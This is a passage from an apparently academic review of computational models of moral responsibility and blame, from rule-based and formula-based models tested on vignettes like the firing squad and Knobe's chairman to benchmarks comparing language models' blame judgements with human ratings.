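A second experiment compared the model's final verdicts with those of three rivals. Mao and Gratch (2005), in *Evaluating Social Causality and Responsibility Models*, had already reported its results. They gave 27 staff and graduate students at the same university four stories based on Chockler and Halpern's firing squad:

1. Ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which.
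2. A commander orders the marksmen to shoot, and they do.
3. The marksmen refuse the order. The commander insists, and they shoot.
4. The commander orders them to shoot, but each marksman may choose live bullets or blanks. By tradition, the prisoner goes free if everyone chooses blanks.

The prisoner dies in every story. One rival model always blames whoever directly caused the death, and another always blames the highest authority. The third is Chockler and Halpern's formula. The table shows whom each model blames and whether this matches the most common human answer:

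| Story | Most people blamed | Direct cause | Highest authority | Chockler and Halpern | Mao and Gratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all the marksmen | the one with live bullets: no | none: no | all the marksmen: yes | all the marksmen: yes |
| 2 | the commander | the one with live bullets: no | the commander: yes | the commander and all the marksmen: no | the commander: yes |
| 3 | the commander | the one with live bullets: no | the commander: yes | the commander and all the marksmen: no | the commander: yes |
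| 4 | those with live bullets, with or without the commander | those with live bullets: partly | the commander: no | depends on how the modeller sets it up | those with live bullets: partly |

Mao and Gratch's model assigns blame to the commander in the second story because the marksmen accept his order without any sign of wanting to shoot, and the live bullets are already in place. In the fourth story, the marksmen who had live bullets had chosen them, so the order did not coerce them to kill. More people blamed the commander when the marksmen had first refused, which suggests that resistance affects people's judgments even though it doesn't change the model's output.

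In the first story, 19 people blamed all the marksmen, three blamed only the one with live bullets, and five blamed nobody. Mao and Gratch's model and Chockler and Halpern's formula both match the majority, but for different reasons. The formula assigns each marksman blame based on the chance that his rifle was the live one. Mao and Gratch's model infers that all ten intended the death, and treats the nine with blanks as having tried and failed to kill. Some participants reasoned instead that the marksmen had decided as a group and were collectively responsible.

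The scoring is harsh on Chockler and Halpern's model. In the second and third stories, their formula assigns a blame of 1 to the commander and only 1/10 to each marksman. Mao and Gratch count this as a mismatch because everyone gets some blame, but the formula assigns the most blame to the commander, as most people do. Mao and Gratch's own model still has the best record, with three matches and one partial match. However, four stories are very few, and they vary the factors that the model was built to use.

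### Spreading the blame

The fourth firing-squad story already hints at the model's main failure. It names the marksmen with live bullets, while many people blamed the commander as well. The chairman experiment shows the problem more clearly, because participants rated each person separately:

| Story | Blame for the chairman | Blame for the vice-president | Model's choice | Model's degree of responsibility |
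|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 3.00 | 3.73 | vice-president | low |
| Warning | 5.63 | 3.77 | chairman | low |
| Objection | 5.63 | 3.23 | chairman | low |
| Free choice | 4.13 | 5.20 | vice-president | high |

The model always blames the person whom people blamed more, but it assigns no blame to the other. People gave the vice-president an average rating of 3.77 for following the order in the warning story, and they gave the chairman 4.13 when the vice-president was free to choose. The scale started at 1, labelled "little", so people could not give a zero, but both averages are far above 1.

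The model also gets the degrees of responsibility wrong. It assigns the chairman in the warning story the same low responsibility as the vice-president in the no-warning story, who did not know the programme would do harm. Yet people blamed the chairman far more (5.63 against 3.73). The model rates his responsibility as low because he did not intend the harm. Most participants agreed that he did not intend it, but they did not treat this as a reason to blame him much less.

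Tomai and Forbus, two computer scientists at Northwestern University, built an alternative that can blame several people to different degrees. Their model uses qualitative reasoning, which ranks quantities such as intention and coercion as larger or smaller without giving them exact numbers. This suits the psychological theories, in which more coercion reduces responsibility by an unspecified amount.

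The model first sorts people into Shaver's grades of responsibility and then compares people within each grade. A person who acts intentionally and without coercion is more responsible than anyone in the lower grades. Within the grades, it uses these rules:

- Among people who did not know about the harm, those closer to the source of the false information are more responsible, because they had more control.
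- Among people under coercion, those who had shown that they did not want to act are less responsible, because the coercion was stronger.
- Among people who acted intentionally and freely, responsibility rises with the strength of their intention.

Tomai and Forbus also hold that a superior who knows a subordinate might cause harm and does nothing to prevent it has abdicated authority and shares responsibility. The chairman does this in the free-choice story, but his intention counts as weaker than the vice-president's because he did not know what the vice-president would choose.

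They tested the model on Mao and Gratch's data, using a language-processing program to turn the stories into logical statements and settling ambiguous sentences themselves. This is the order it produced, with people's average blame in brackets:

| Grade | Order within the grade |
|---|---|
| Did not know | chairman, no warning (3.00) < vice-president, no warning (3.73) |
| Intended it under coercion | vice-president, objection (3.23) < vice-president, warning (3.77) |
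| Intended it freely | chairman, free choice (4.13) < vice-president, free choice (5.20), chairman, warning (5.63), and chairman, objection (5.63) |

The four stories contain eight people to judge, which makes 28 pairs. The model ranked one person as more blameworthy in 21 pairs, and these rankings all matched the human averages. It did not rank the other seven pairs, which include all four comparisons between someone who did not know about the harm and someone who was coerced.

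Sixteen of the 21 comparisons behind the perfect score follow from a single distinction, between the four people who acted intentionally and freely and the four who did not. The model had also changed in response to the same data. A year earlier, Tomai and Forbus's *Plenty of Blame to Go Around* had kept Shaver's strict order, which treats knowingly causing harm under coercion as worse than causing it unknowingly. That version got 23 pairs right, left four undecided and got one wrong. In the pair it got wrong, people blamed the vice-president who objected and then obeyed (3.23) less than the one who unknowingly caused the harm (3.73). The later version removed the error by no longer ranking these two grades.

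That error may be the most interesting result, because it counts against a step in Shaver's theory. The vice-president in the objection story tried to prevent the harm, while the one in the no-warning story proposed the harmful programme. Tomai and Forbus suspect that people were responding to what each vice-president wanted, which the theory does not treat separately from intention. The groups were small and differed by only half a point, so a larger experiment would be needed to confirm the difference.

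The improvement on blame also introduces an error about intention. Tomai and Forbus assume that anyone who is certain of a result and goes ahead intends it at least to some extent. This correctly puts the chairman from the warning story in the top grade of blame, given his rating of 5.63, but two thirds of the participants had said that he did not intend the harm. Mao and Gratch's model matches the majority on his intention but underestimates his blame. To match people on both, a model would need to give knowledge of the harm heavy weight in assigning blame without treating it as intent.

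A ranking by blame is also not enough for every purpose. It can show that the chairman deserves more blame than the vice-president, but not whether either deserves enough blame to be reported.

### Excuses and duties

Neither model includes excuses or justifications, although these are the last step in Shaver's theory. Both models would therefore assign the same high responsibility to someone who deliberately shoots an attacker in self-defence as to someone who shoots without provocation. Mao and Gratch's model also applies the same rules to good and bad outcomes, so it cannot reproduce the difference between the harm and help versions of Knobe's story. Mao and Gratch suggest separate rules for credit and blame as a next step.

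In their 2005 report, Mao and Gratch note that an obligation can come from a role as well as from something a person says. But in the full set of 43 rules, only orders and superiors' requests create obligations. Roles determine only who has authority over whom. The rules therefore give the vice-president a duty to obey the chairman but no duty to protect the environment or argue back.

People seem to expect more of a vice-president. Eight of the 30 participants denied that the chairman had coerced the vice-president in the warning story, and half of them cited the line in which the vice-president says "Ok" and starts the programme. Mao and Gratch infer that these participants expected the vice-president to negotiate first. This expectation could also help explain why the vice-president's blame stayed as high as 3.77 but fell to 3.23 when the vice-president objected.

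*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, a more recent paper that Mao co-wrote, defines an obligation as a duty to prevent harm, such as a parent's duty to supervise a child. Pressure from an order falls under a separate variable, voluntariness. A duty to prevent harm is a reason to hold a person more responsible, whereas an obligation to obey in the 2012 model can shift responsibility away from them.

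The benchmark also includes a simple rule based on the 2012 model. It still starts from labels that people have assigned to each story, so it doesn't have to work out from the text who had which duty. That isn't easy for people either. Two social psychologists rated how responsible each person in the English stories was. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.91 for stories in which nobody was answerable for anyone else, 0.81 for chains of command, and 0.77 when one person had a duty to supervise another.

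## Combining cause, intention and alternatives into a degree of blame

The coercion rules give a yes/no answer: the chairman's order either forced the vice-president to run the harmful programme or it didn't. But the vice-president could usually refuse at a price, and the blame for obeying seems to depend on how high that price is. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner built this idea into a formula for blameworthiness. For each thing the agent could have done instead, the formula combines how much less likely the bad outcome would have been with how much more the alternative would have cost the agent:

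difference made = P(outcome, given the action) − P(outcome, given the alternative), or 0 if this is negative

blameworthiness = difference made × (N − extra cost) / N

The cost can be effort, time, distress or danger, and the extra cost is 0 if the alternative would have had a lower cost. N sets how much cost counts as an excuse. It must be larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less cost matters. The agent's overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest score across the alternatives.

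Suppose the programme has a 90% chance of harming the environment. If the vice-president refuses to run it, the chairman may find someone else, so the risk falls only to 30%, and the vice-president may lose a job worth 40 units. Objecting and proposing a cleaner plan would cut the risk to 60% and cost 5 units. With N = 100, these invented numbers give:

| Alternative | Difference made | Extra cost | Blameworthiness |
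|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 40 | 0.6 × 60/100 = 0.36 |
| Object first | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 5 | 0.3 × 95/100 = 0.285 |

The vice-president's degree of blameworthiness is therefore 0.36. It would be 0.6 if refusing had no cost, so the formula distinguishes a threatened vice-president from a willing one, which Chockler and Halpern's formula cannot do. If refusing cost 60 units, the score for failing to refuse would drop to 0.24. The vice-president's blameworthiness would then be 0.285, the higher score for failing to object. Some of Mao and Gratch's participants seem to have reasoned like this when they expected the vice-president to argue before obeying.

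The degree of blame depends heavily on N. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. The difference made is 1, the largest possible. If Bob's life counts as 100 units, his blameworthiness for doing nothing is about 0.01 when N is 101, but 0.9 when N is 1,000. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the size of the discount is "somewhat subjective", so two modellers who agree on every fact can still assign Bob very different degrees of blame.

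As in Chockler and Halpern's formula, the probabilities don't have to be the agent's own. Each outcome gets a separate blame score. Suppose six people are about to die, and pulling a lever would give one of them an 80% chance of survival but wouldn't help the other five. A person who does nothing gets 0 for the five deaths and, if pulling the lever is no burden, 0.8 for the sixth.

Intention plays no part in this score, so someone who diverts a trolley from five people towards one is fully blameworthy for the one death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately and give no rule for weighing it against blameworthiness. They do use it in their formula for praise, which is zero for any outcome the agent did not intend. This roughly reproduces the asymmetry in how people judge the chairman, because he is blamed for the harm whether or not he intended it, but gets no praise for the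 help, which is a side effect. However, the asymmetry is an assumption of the formula, so it doesn't explain why people judge this way.

In other cases the formula may depart from ordinary judgement. Suppose Jones poisons Smith, unaware that Black would otherwise have persuaded him to shoot Smith. If Black was certain to succeed, the formula gives Jones a blameworthiness of 0 for a death he caused on purpose. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable and point out that such certainty is unrealistic. But even a 95% chance of Black succeeding would give Jones a score of at most 0.05, and many people would surely blame a poisoner far more than that.

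Groups are also a problem, because if every fisherman expects the others to overfish, each gets a low blame score when the stock collapses, even though together they could have saved it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest dividing the group's blame using Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, but leave the details open. They worked through examples like these and did not compare the scores with people's ratings.

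### Learning the numbers from people's choices

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula for degree of blame needs probabilities and costs as inputs. *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility* (Hammond and Belle, 2018) tried to learn them from data. Its program learns how likely each decision and outcome is in each situation. It then infers how much people value the outcomes, assuming they choose an option in proportion to its expected value, and puts the results into the formula.

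One test used a small survey of trolley dilemmas. Each track held one person, five people, 100 people, a pet, a best friend or the participant's family. Participants could do nothing, flip a switch that works 60% of the time, push whoever was on the side track in front of the trolley (which works 80% of the time), or jump in front of it themselves and save everyone else. The survey produced 360 answers to 30 dilemmas, or about 12 each. In all 30, the choice the trained model rated most likely was also the participants' most common choice.

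The blame scores also moved in sensible directions. In one case, 100 people are on the main track, and the group on the side track may be either strangers or the participant's family. When the probability that the side-track group was family rose from 0.3 to 0.6, the blame for killing the family by flipping the switch rose from 0.264 to 0.554. The blame for letting the 100 die fell from 0.153 to 0.110, because saving them was now more likely to kill the family.

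But the survey asked people what they would do, not how much they would blame anyone, so there were no human blame ratings to compare with these scores. The program also infers how burdensome an action is from people's choices, so if few people would sacrifice themselves, it assigns less blame to those who avoid doing so. That seems fair for self-sacrifice, but the program would reduce blame for any common form of selfishness in the same way. It is also uncertain whether choices reveal these burdens. In data from a management game, Hammond and Belle found no clear sign that players more often chose the strategies that left them happier, though the players may not have reported their strategies accurately.

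### What the action reveals and how much it mattered

Psychologists have approached the problem from the other direction, starting with people's ratings and looking for the judgements that predict them. The earlier model of goalkeepers and game-show contestants based credit and blame on how an action changes an observer's expectations of the agent. Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues, in *Lucky or clever?*, added a causal part:

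responsibility = α + w₁ × change in expected future results + w₂ × pivotality

Pivotality is Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, 1 / (k + 1). The constant α and the weights w₁ and w₂ convert the result to the scale that participants used.

Take a goalkeeper who jumps to the side where the striker shoots only 20% of the time, and lets in a goal. These are the chances that he is each type of goalkeeper, with expected results on a scale from 0 to 1:

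| Type | Expected results | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | 0 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Skilled | 1 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

His expected results fall from 0.43 × 0.63 + 0.31 = 0.58 to 0.24 × 0.63 + 0.15 = 0.30, a change of −0.28. The model predicts a blame rating of 70 out of 100, and participants gave him 77. If he had jumped to the 80% side and missed, the change would have been only −0.09. The model predicts 40 for that case, and participants gave 32. Participants estimated the chances in the last column themselves, so this is more a test of how their opinion of the goalkeeper leads to blame than of how they formed that opinion.

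A goalkeeper's choice is always pivotal, since jumping the other way would have saved the shot. To vary pivotality, the team asked 41 people about gardeners who choose between a fertiliser that works 30% of the time and one that works 70% of the time. Participants also learned whether the other fertiliser would have worked. If the flower would have died either way, the gardener's pivotality is 1/2. These are the average blame ratings for a dead flower, with the model's predictions in brackets:

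| Fertiliser chosen | The other would have worked | The other would have failed too |
|---|---|---|
| Works 30% of the time | 74 (68) | 36 (40) |
| Works 70% of the time | 33 (39) | 20 (17) |

Both parts matter, and their fitted weights were equal (28 each on a common scale). But simply adding them does not seem quite right. In the table, pivotality raised blame by 38 points for the worse fertiliser and 13 for the better one, while the model predicts 28 and 22. People seem to care more about the difference an action made when the action was also a poor choice.

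### Votes in a committee

Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions*, extended the model to outcomes that several people produce together. Participants read about political committees voting on a policy. They saw each member's party and vote, which party supported the policy, and how many votes it needed to pass.

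The model first predicts that members will vote with their party, then adjusts this prediction based on the other votes. For example, if members of the opposing party also support a policy, it is probably a good one. A vote's surprise is the gap between the actual vote (1 for yes, 0 for no) and the predicted one. A more surprising vote reveals more about the member's own preferences. The causal part of the model also includes the number of votes that contributed to the outcome, because people may see each contribution as less important when there are more of them.

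In the first experiment, 40 people rated how surprising and how important particular votes were. The model's correlations with their average ratings were 0.98 for surprise and 0.92 for importance. In the second, 208 other people rated members' responsibility in 170 scenarios. The best-fitting weights, on a scale from 0 to 100, were:

responsibility = 59.94 + 21.68 × surprise + 13.52 × pivotality − 5.72 × number of contributing votes

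Suppose a member defies the party line to cast the only yes vote for a policy that needs just one. With a surprise of 0.7, the prediction is 59.94 + 15.18 + 13.52 − 5.72, or about 83. If all five members vote yes on such a policy, each has a pivotality of 1/5. For a member who follows the party line, with a surprise of 0.3, the prediction is about 41. (The surprise values are invented.)

The predictions correlated with average responsibility ratings at 0.77. The causal part accounted for nearly all of this fit, since the correlation was still 0.76 without surprise but only 0.29 with surprise alone. Even so, the version that included surprise did better on a statistical test of how well each version predicts new answers. For the 24 scenarios that both experiments used, the first group's ratings of surprise and importance predicted the second group's ratings of responsibility with a correlation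 of 0.86. This is good evidence for the theory because the two sets of ratings came from different people.

The policies in these scenarios had no moral content, so Langenhoff and colleagues then compared a vote to put government documents in the Arial font with a vote to bring back corporal punishment in schools. The 236 people in the analysis held a voter about 38 points more responsible in the font case when the vote was fully pivotal than when it was not pivotal at all. For corporal punishment, the difference was only 9 points, too small to rule out no effect. Pivotality made no difference to how morally wrong people thought the vote was.

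In a final experiment, 50 people rated votes on 24 policies of varying badness. Responsibility ratings correlated almost perfectly with the importance of the vote (0.99) and only weakly with how bad the policy was (0.11). Wrongness ratings correlated strongly with badness (0.96) and hardly at all with importance (−0.03). Participants answered all the questions about a vote on one screen, with importance and surprise first, which may have strengthened the link between importance and responsibility. Even so, the contrast is a reason not to treat a responsibility score as a blame score, since a person can be very responsible for something harmless, such as a change of font. The goalkeeper and gardener experiments asked about blame and credit, whereas the committee experiments asked who was "responsible".

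### Helping, hindering and simulated alternatives

The skill or preferences that an action reveals are not quite the same as the person's intention. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg include intention itself in the calculation in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, which builds on a model they first presented in 2023. In their animated grid world, a red figure tries to reach a star before time runs out. A blue figure, which can move boxes, tries to help or hinder it.

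The model gives blue a share of red's rewards. The share is positive if blue wants to help and negative if it wants to hinder. Inverse planning works back from blue's moves to this share. To measure the difference blue made, the program removes blue, reruns red's journey many times with some randomness, and counts how often the result changes. The two parts then combine:

responsibility = α + β₁ × intention + β₂ × counterfactual

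Intention is how likely it is that blue meant to produce the result, and counterfactual is how likely it is that the result would have been different without blue.

In the first experiment, 200 people watched 30 scenes. Separate groups of 50 rated blue's intention, red's chances without blue, blue's effort, and blue's responsibility. The planner's inferences correlated with the intention ratings at 0.93, and the simulations with the counterfactual ratings at 0.97. To predict responsibility, Wu and colleagues then combined the other groups' ratings, which gave this equation, with everything on a scale from 0 to 100:

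responsibility = 2.68 + 0.69 × intention + 0.25 × counterfactual

If people are 95% sure that blue meant to stop red, and red fails, the model predicts a rating of 91 if red had a 90% chance of succeeding alone, but 71 if the chance was 10%. Replacing intention with effort lowered the correlation with responsibility ratings from 0.93 to 0.74. This makes sense because blue can work just as hard to hinder as to help. A simpler model based on visible features, such as the number of steps each figure took, had a correlation of 0.65.

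In the second experiment, with 150 people and 24 scenes, the figures also reasoned about each other. Blue could now hinder red without changing the grid, by pretending to help. For instance, blue could pick up a box as if to clear the way and then leave it there, so that red had to turn back. The weights shifted to 0.38 for intention and 0.55 for the counterfactual.

The combined model again fitted the average ratings best, but it was the best fit for only 14 of the 50 individuals who rated responsibility, down from 30 in the first experiment. The counterfactual-only version best fitted about 20 people, and the intention-only version best fitted the rest. When people each rely mainly on one factor, their average ratings can look as if each person combined both. Wu and colleagues suggest that people were less certain about these scenes and so differed in what they relied on.

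This table compares the correlations with and without each part. The person part is disposition in the top two rows and intention in the others.

| Experiments | Both parts | Person part only | Causal part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goalkeepers, contestants and gardeners | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Committee votes | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| Helping and hindering, simple figures | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Helping and hindering, figures that reason about each other | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

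Using both parts together always worked best, though sometimes only by a small margin, and which part mattered more varied between settings. The researchers fitted new weights for each setting in the last three rows. The experiments are therefore strong evidence about which judgements influence how people assign responsibility, but they don't provide a formula for predicting how much each judgement will count in a new kind of story.

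A third experiment measured how responsible people held red, the figure who was helped or hindered. Red and blue met twice, and red always failed the second time. One group of 50 people saw both rounds, and another saw only the second. Those who saw both held red much more responsible (72.7 against 44.0) and blue somewhat less (49.9 against 59.5). To predict the ratings of red, the model changes a belief instead of removing a figure, and tests whether red would have succeeded if it had learned from the first round. The model's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.79 for red and 0.98 for blue. Wu and colleagues connect the result to victim blaming, in which people focus on what the victim could have done differently.

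Tsirtsis, Gomez Rodriguez and Gerstenberg (2024), in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, applied similar ideas to a person and an AI system that share the driving of a car over a series of actions. Their model is based on how unexpected each agent's action was and what would have happened if that agent had acted differently. People's judgements depended on both factors and on how much each agent had actually contributed to the outcome. Actual contribution was also the factor that best explained most language models' blame ratings in the box-lifting game.

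### What a written story leaves out

These models work in settings where someone has already specified the options and what each would lead to. In the grid world, the program has every legal move and can replay the scene without blue. The committee case states the votes and the threshold. But the chairman story gives no list of other projects, no probability that the environment would have suffered anyway, and no figure for how much he would have lost by rejecting the programme. Removing the chairman would change much less if a rival firm would have built the same thing.

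Readers fill such gaps from general knowledge, but a modeller has to choose numbers and can easily choose ones that produce a sensible-looking verdict. A language model could estimate the numbers instead, as in the systems that build models of agents from descriptions. Researchers would then need to check both the estimates and the formula, because any agreement with people would depend on both.

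Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula also leaves out duties. It gives a lifeguard and a tourist the same score for ignoring a drowning swimmer if their options, chances of success and costs are the same. The surprise term in the committee model could capture some of the difference, because people expect a lifeguard to act, but only if someone includes that expectation in the model's inputs.

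## Language models judging whole vignettes

A language model takes the story and the question as text and produces an answer, filling the gaps with what it learned in training. It doesn't need a list of the chairman's options or an estimate of each one's outcome. It may assign more blame to a lifeguard than to a tourist for ignoring a drowning swimmer, even without a written rule about lifeguards.

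The tradeoff is that a language model gives an answer such as "high" or "5 out of 7" without a record of the steps behind it. When Mao and Gratch's program gave an odd verdict, researchers could trace it to a particular rule. With a language model, they mostly have to work out what affects the answer by changing the story and seeing whether the answer changes.

The answer also depends on how they ask for it. The benchmark in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, from October 2026, used four kinds of prompt:

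- direct: the model gives only its answer
- step by step: it analyses the story first
- self-review: it gives a first answer with a brief reason, looks for facts it missed, and then gives a final answer
- theory-guided: it considers intention, voluntariness, foreknowledge, controllability and obligation before answering

The theory-guided prompt names the five variables but doesn't give their values. Averaged over 32 models, exact agreement with the human labels was 43.1% for the step-by-step prompt, 41.9% for theory-guided, 40.5% for direct and 40.3% for self-review. Agreement changed much more for some individual models, in both directions. Switching from the direct prompt to the theory-guided one raised Kimi-K2.5's agreement on blame from 51% to 58% but lowered GPT-5-nano's from 50% to 44%. So telling a model which facts psychologists think matter doesn't reliably make it judge as people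 do.

### Eight human experiments, repeated

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, gave eight existing experiments to GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. They asked for numbers without explanations and requested 100 sets of answers from each model per experiment, or 200 for the one on consent. To get varied answers, they set a fairly high "temperature", which makes the choice of each word more random.

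One of the eight was Knobe's chairman vignette. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro always called the harm intentional and never called the help intentional, while 82% of Knobe's participants called the harm intentional and 23% called the help intentional. Llama 2 showed a weaker version of the same effect. Although Claude 2.1's answers about intention were more extreme than people's, its ratings of blame and praise differed less than theirs did.

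For the other seven experiments, the team averaged the answers to each version or question and correlated the averages with people's:

| Experiment | Question | GPT-4 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Is this lie forbidden, allowed or required? | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Moral values | How relevant is each of 15 considerations to right and wrong? | 0.82 | 0.57 to 0.85 |
| Rules | Did this person break the rule? | 0.92 | 0.59 to 0.65 |
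| Hindsight, one outcome shown | How likely was the harm, and how much blame is due? | 0.84 | 0.44 to 0.75 |
| Hindsight, both outcomes shown | The same | 0.96 | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| Consent | Did this person validly consent? | 0.58 | 0.13 to 0.39 |
| Causation | Did this person cause the outcome? | 0.68 | −0.01 to 0.40 |

GPT-4 matched people best nearly everywhere, but the causation experiment is a reason not to rely on that. In one story, Billy enters a room he has been told to stay out of, Suzy is there with permission, and a motion detector goes off. If the detector needs two people to trigger it, people see Billy as more of a cause because he broke the rule. If one person is enough, breaking the rule makes him seem less of a cause. All four models raised the rule-breaker's rating in the first case. In the second, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro raised it again, unlike people. Claude 2.1 and Llama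 2 lowered it, but by so little that it could be chance. Claude 2.1 may therefore have got the key pattern right with a correlation of about zero, while GPT-4 got it wrong with the best correlation of the four.

The models judged consent differently from people, in a way that looks more sensible. People thought that a capable adult who agreed without thinking it through gave consent at least as valid as that of one who had thought carefully. All the models rated the careless consent as less valid. GPT-4 gave higher ratings than people overall, while Llama 2's ratings were so low that, on average, it judged even the consent of careful and capable adults to be invalid.

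The hindsight experiments concern cases like that of two equally drunk drivers, one of whom hits a pedestrian while the other gets home safely. People judge the unlucky driver more harshly and even think the accident was more likely beforehand. The largest of these differences among people was 0.83 standard deviations, while the differences for GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 ranged from 1.43 to 5.97.

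Part of this exaggeration comes from measuring effects in standard deviations, which are smaller when answers are less spread out. The models' answers had an average standard deviation of 0.88, against 1.62 for people's, so the same one-point gap between the two drivers would count as 1.1 standard deviations for the models and 0.6 for people. That would nearly double an effect, but it isn't enough to explain the largest ones, so the models do seem to have reacted more strongly to the outcome than people did.

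When people see both outcomes side by side, most of the differences in their ratings shrink, presumably because they notice that the drivers behaved identically. The effect was stronger in GPT-4, which showed no clear difference in its ratings of risk, recklessness or negligence, though it still gave the unlucky agent more blame and punishment. Most of Llama 2's differences grew instead, yet its answers had a correlation of 0.82 with people's in this experiment. The correlation is probably high largely because the calculation appears to mix answers from 0 to 100 with answers from 1 to 7. If so, any model that used both scales as instructed would correlate well with people.

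The models' answers also varied less than people's in every experiment except the one on rules. Almeida and colleagues relate this to the "correct answer" effect, an earlier finding that models answer contested questions as uniformly as if they had one correct answer. Some psychologists have proposed using a model in place of a sample of participants, and the reduced variation is a strong objection to that. It is weaker evidence about how the models judge, since 100 runs of one system are more like asking one person 100 times than like asking 100 people. The team also had to discard many unusable answers, leaving only 28 of Gemini Pro's 100 in the first hindsight experiment, so the comparisons between models are less reliable than they appear in the table.

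### A benchmark built from attribution theory

The eight experiments tested seven concepts, whereas the October 2026 benchmark applies one theory throughout, with new stories and newer models. It has 11 templates based on classic research scenarios, such as a driving test that ends in a collision, a dish that contains an allergen and an intern's mistake. The templates are grouped by the relationship between the people in them. In some, nobody is answerable for anyone else. In others, one person supervises another, or orders pass down a chain of command.

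Each template fixes some of the five attribution variables and varies the rest. Intention here means act intention only. The templates produced 472 stories. The builders also added 864 real conflicts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. A language model rewrote each post as a short neutral story with invented names, a second model checked the result, and people then labelled the variables. Every story is in both English and Chinese.

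In the artillery story, slightly condensed here, a general orders a strike during an exercise and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings, A and B. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning inside A. The platoon leader does know, but orders a soldier to hit A. The soldier also knows, and obeys. The strike injures the workers. The model must say whether each of the three has high, medium, low or no responsibility, and then how much blame each deserves.

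Under Mao and Gratch's 2012 rules, the platoon leader would get all the blame. The general's order didn't coerce anyone into injuring the workers, because it left a harmless option open, while the platoon leader's order gave the soldier no choice. But the soldier knew about the workers and could have spoken up, and the general might have checked the buildings. Because the benchmark has a separate question about each person, a model can assign some blame to all three.

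The best model, Grok-4.3, chose the same label as the human experts on 58.00% of questions, averaged over both tasks and all four prompts. Its rank correlation within each story averaged 0.627, a fairly rough figure because each story has only two or three people to rank. Across all the models, exact agreement was higher for responsibility than for blame (43.1% against 39.8%), but rank correlation was higher for blame (0.400 against 0.348). Models often seem to rank people by blame in the same order as the experts but assign different levels of blame.

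Larger open models did better, and size explained about three quarters of the variation among them in exact agreement. Several companies were represented by small models, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so 58% is not an upper limit for current systems.

The benchmark's rule-based program, modelled on Mao and Gratch's, treats control as a precondition for responsibility, lowers the rating for people who acted under pressure, and raises it for combinations of intention, foreknowledge and duty. Its exact agreement was 33.5% on responsibility (rank correlation 0.303) and 46.9% on blame (0.368). It beat the average language model on blame, but on responsibility it did worse than a program that always gives the most common label, which scored 40.9%.

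That is a poor result for a program that starts from labels instead of the text, but it is only weak evidence against the theory. The program treats an unspecified variable as absent, so it counts a person whose duty is unclear as having no duty. A better set of rules could easily score higher.

The scores vary with the relationship between the people in the story:

| Stories | Grok-4.3, responsibility | Rules, responsibility | Grok-4.3, blame | Rules, blame |
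|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody answerable for anyone else | 52% | 35% | 61% | 46% |
| One person supervises another | 39% | 20% | 46% | 29% |
| Chain of command | 48% | 17% | 62% | 50% |
| Reddit conflicts | 67% | 43% | 60% | 51% |

In chains of command, Grok-4.3 matched the experts on blame as often as anywhere else, but the correlation for its ranking of responsibility was only 0.32, compared with 0.67 when nobody was answerable for anyone else. GPT-5-mini's correlation fell similarly, from 0.65 to 0.30. Orders seem to reduce models' agreement with people about who is answerable more than their agreement about who behaved badly. Supervision was harder still for Grok-4.3, but GPT-5-mini matched the experts on blame most often there (67%), so no kind of relationship was consistently the hardest.

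Scores also depend on which variables are present. These are the rates of exact agreement on blame:

| Variable | GPT-5-mini, absent | GPT-5-mini, present | Grok-4.3, absent | Grok-4.3, present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | 33% | 54% | 62% | 59% |
| Voluntariness | 56% | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Foreknowledge | 36% | 60% | 59% | 61% |
| Controllability | 37% | 55% | 58% | 61% |
| Obligation | 44% | 49% | 62% | 59% |

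GPT-5-mini did much worse on stories about people who had not meant to act, had not known what would happen or could not have prevented it, which are the cases where an excuse is most likely to apply. Grok-4.3 shows no such weakness. The table doesn't show whether GPT-5-mini blamed these people too much or too little, and the stories in each column also differ in other ways. A separate part of the study looks for the same variables in models' internal activity.

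"Human" agreement here means agreement with the benchmark's two social psychologists. They labelled 8,800 questions independently and agreed on 86.8% of them. The researchers then dropped the 1,161 questions they disagreed on, leaving 7,639. Disagreement was more common on the Reddit conflicts, which lost 17% of their questions, than on the template stories, which lost 11%. The remaining questions are probably clearer than real disputes tend to be, so disagreement among people is not the main explanation for the models' 58%.

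The experts worked from written definitions of the four labels. "Medium" responsibility, for example, meant a substantial contribution limited by mitigating factors. The models' prompts contained only the labels, so some of the mismatches may come from different ideas of what "medium" means. That would also help explain why models rank people's blame better than they label it. Giving the models the same definitions would be an easy way to test this.

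### Responsible, but still in line for the kidney

The benchmark tests only the verdicts models reach. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) studied what models do with those verdicts. In their main vignettes, two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no harmful habits, while Patient B drank heavily, smoked, took drugs or, in some versions, ate badly, which may have contributed to the disease. The team tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, and compared their answers with people's answers from an earlier study.

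The models and people gave almost identical average ratings of Patient B's responsibility for the habit, 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5, though scores so close to the top of the scale leave little room to differ. Models with extended reasoning also closely matched people on whether Patient B was responsible for the disease and for missing out on a kidney, while models without it gave lower ratings.

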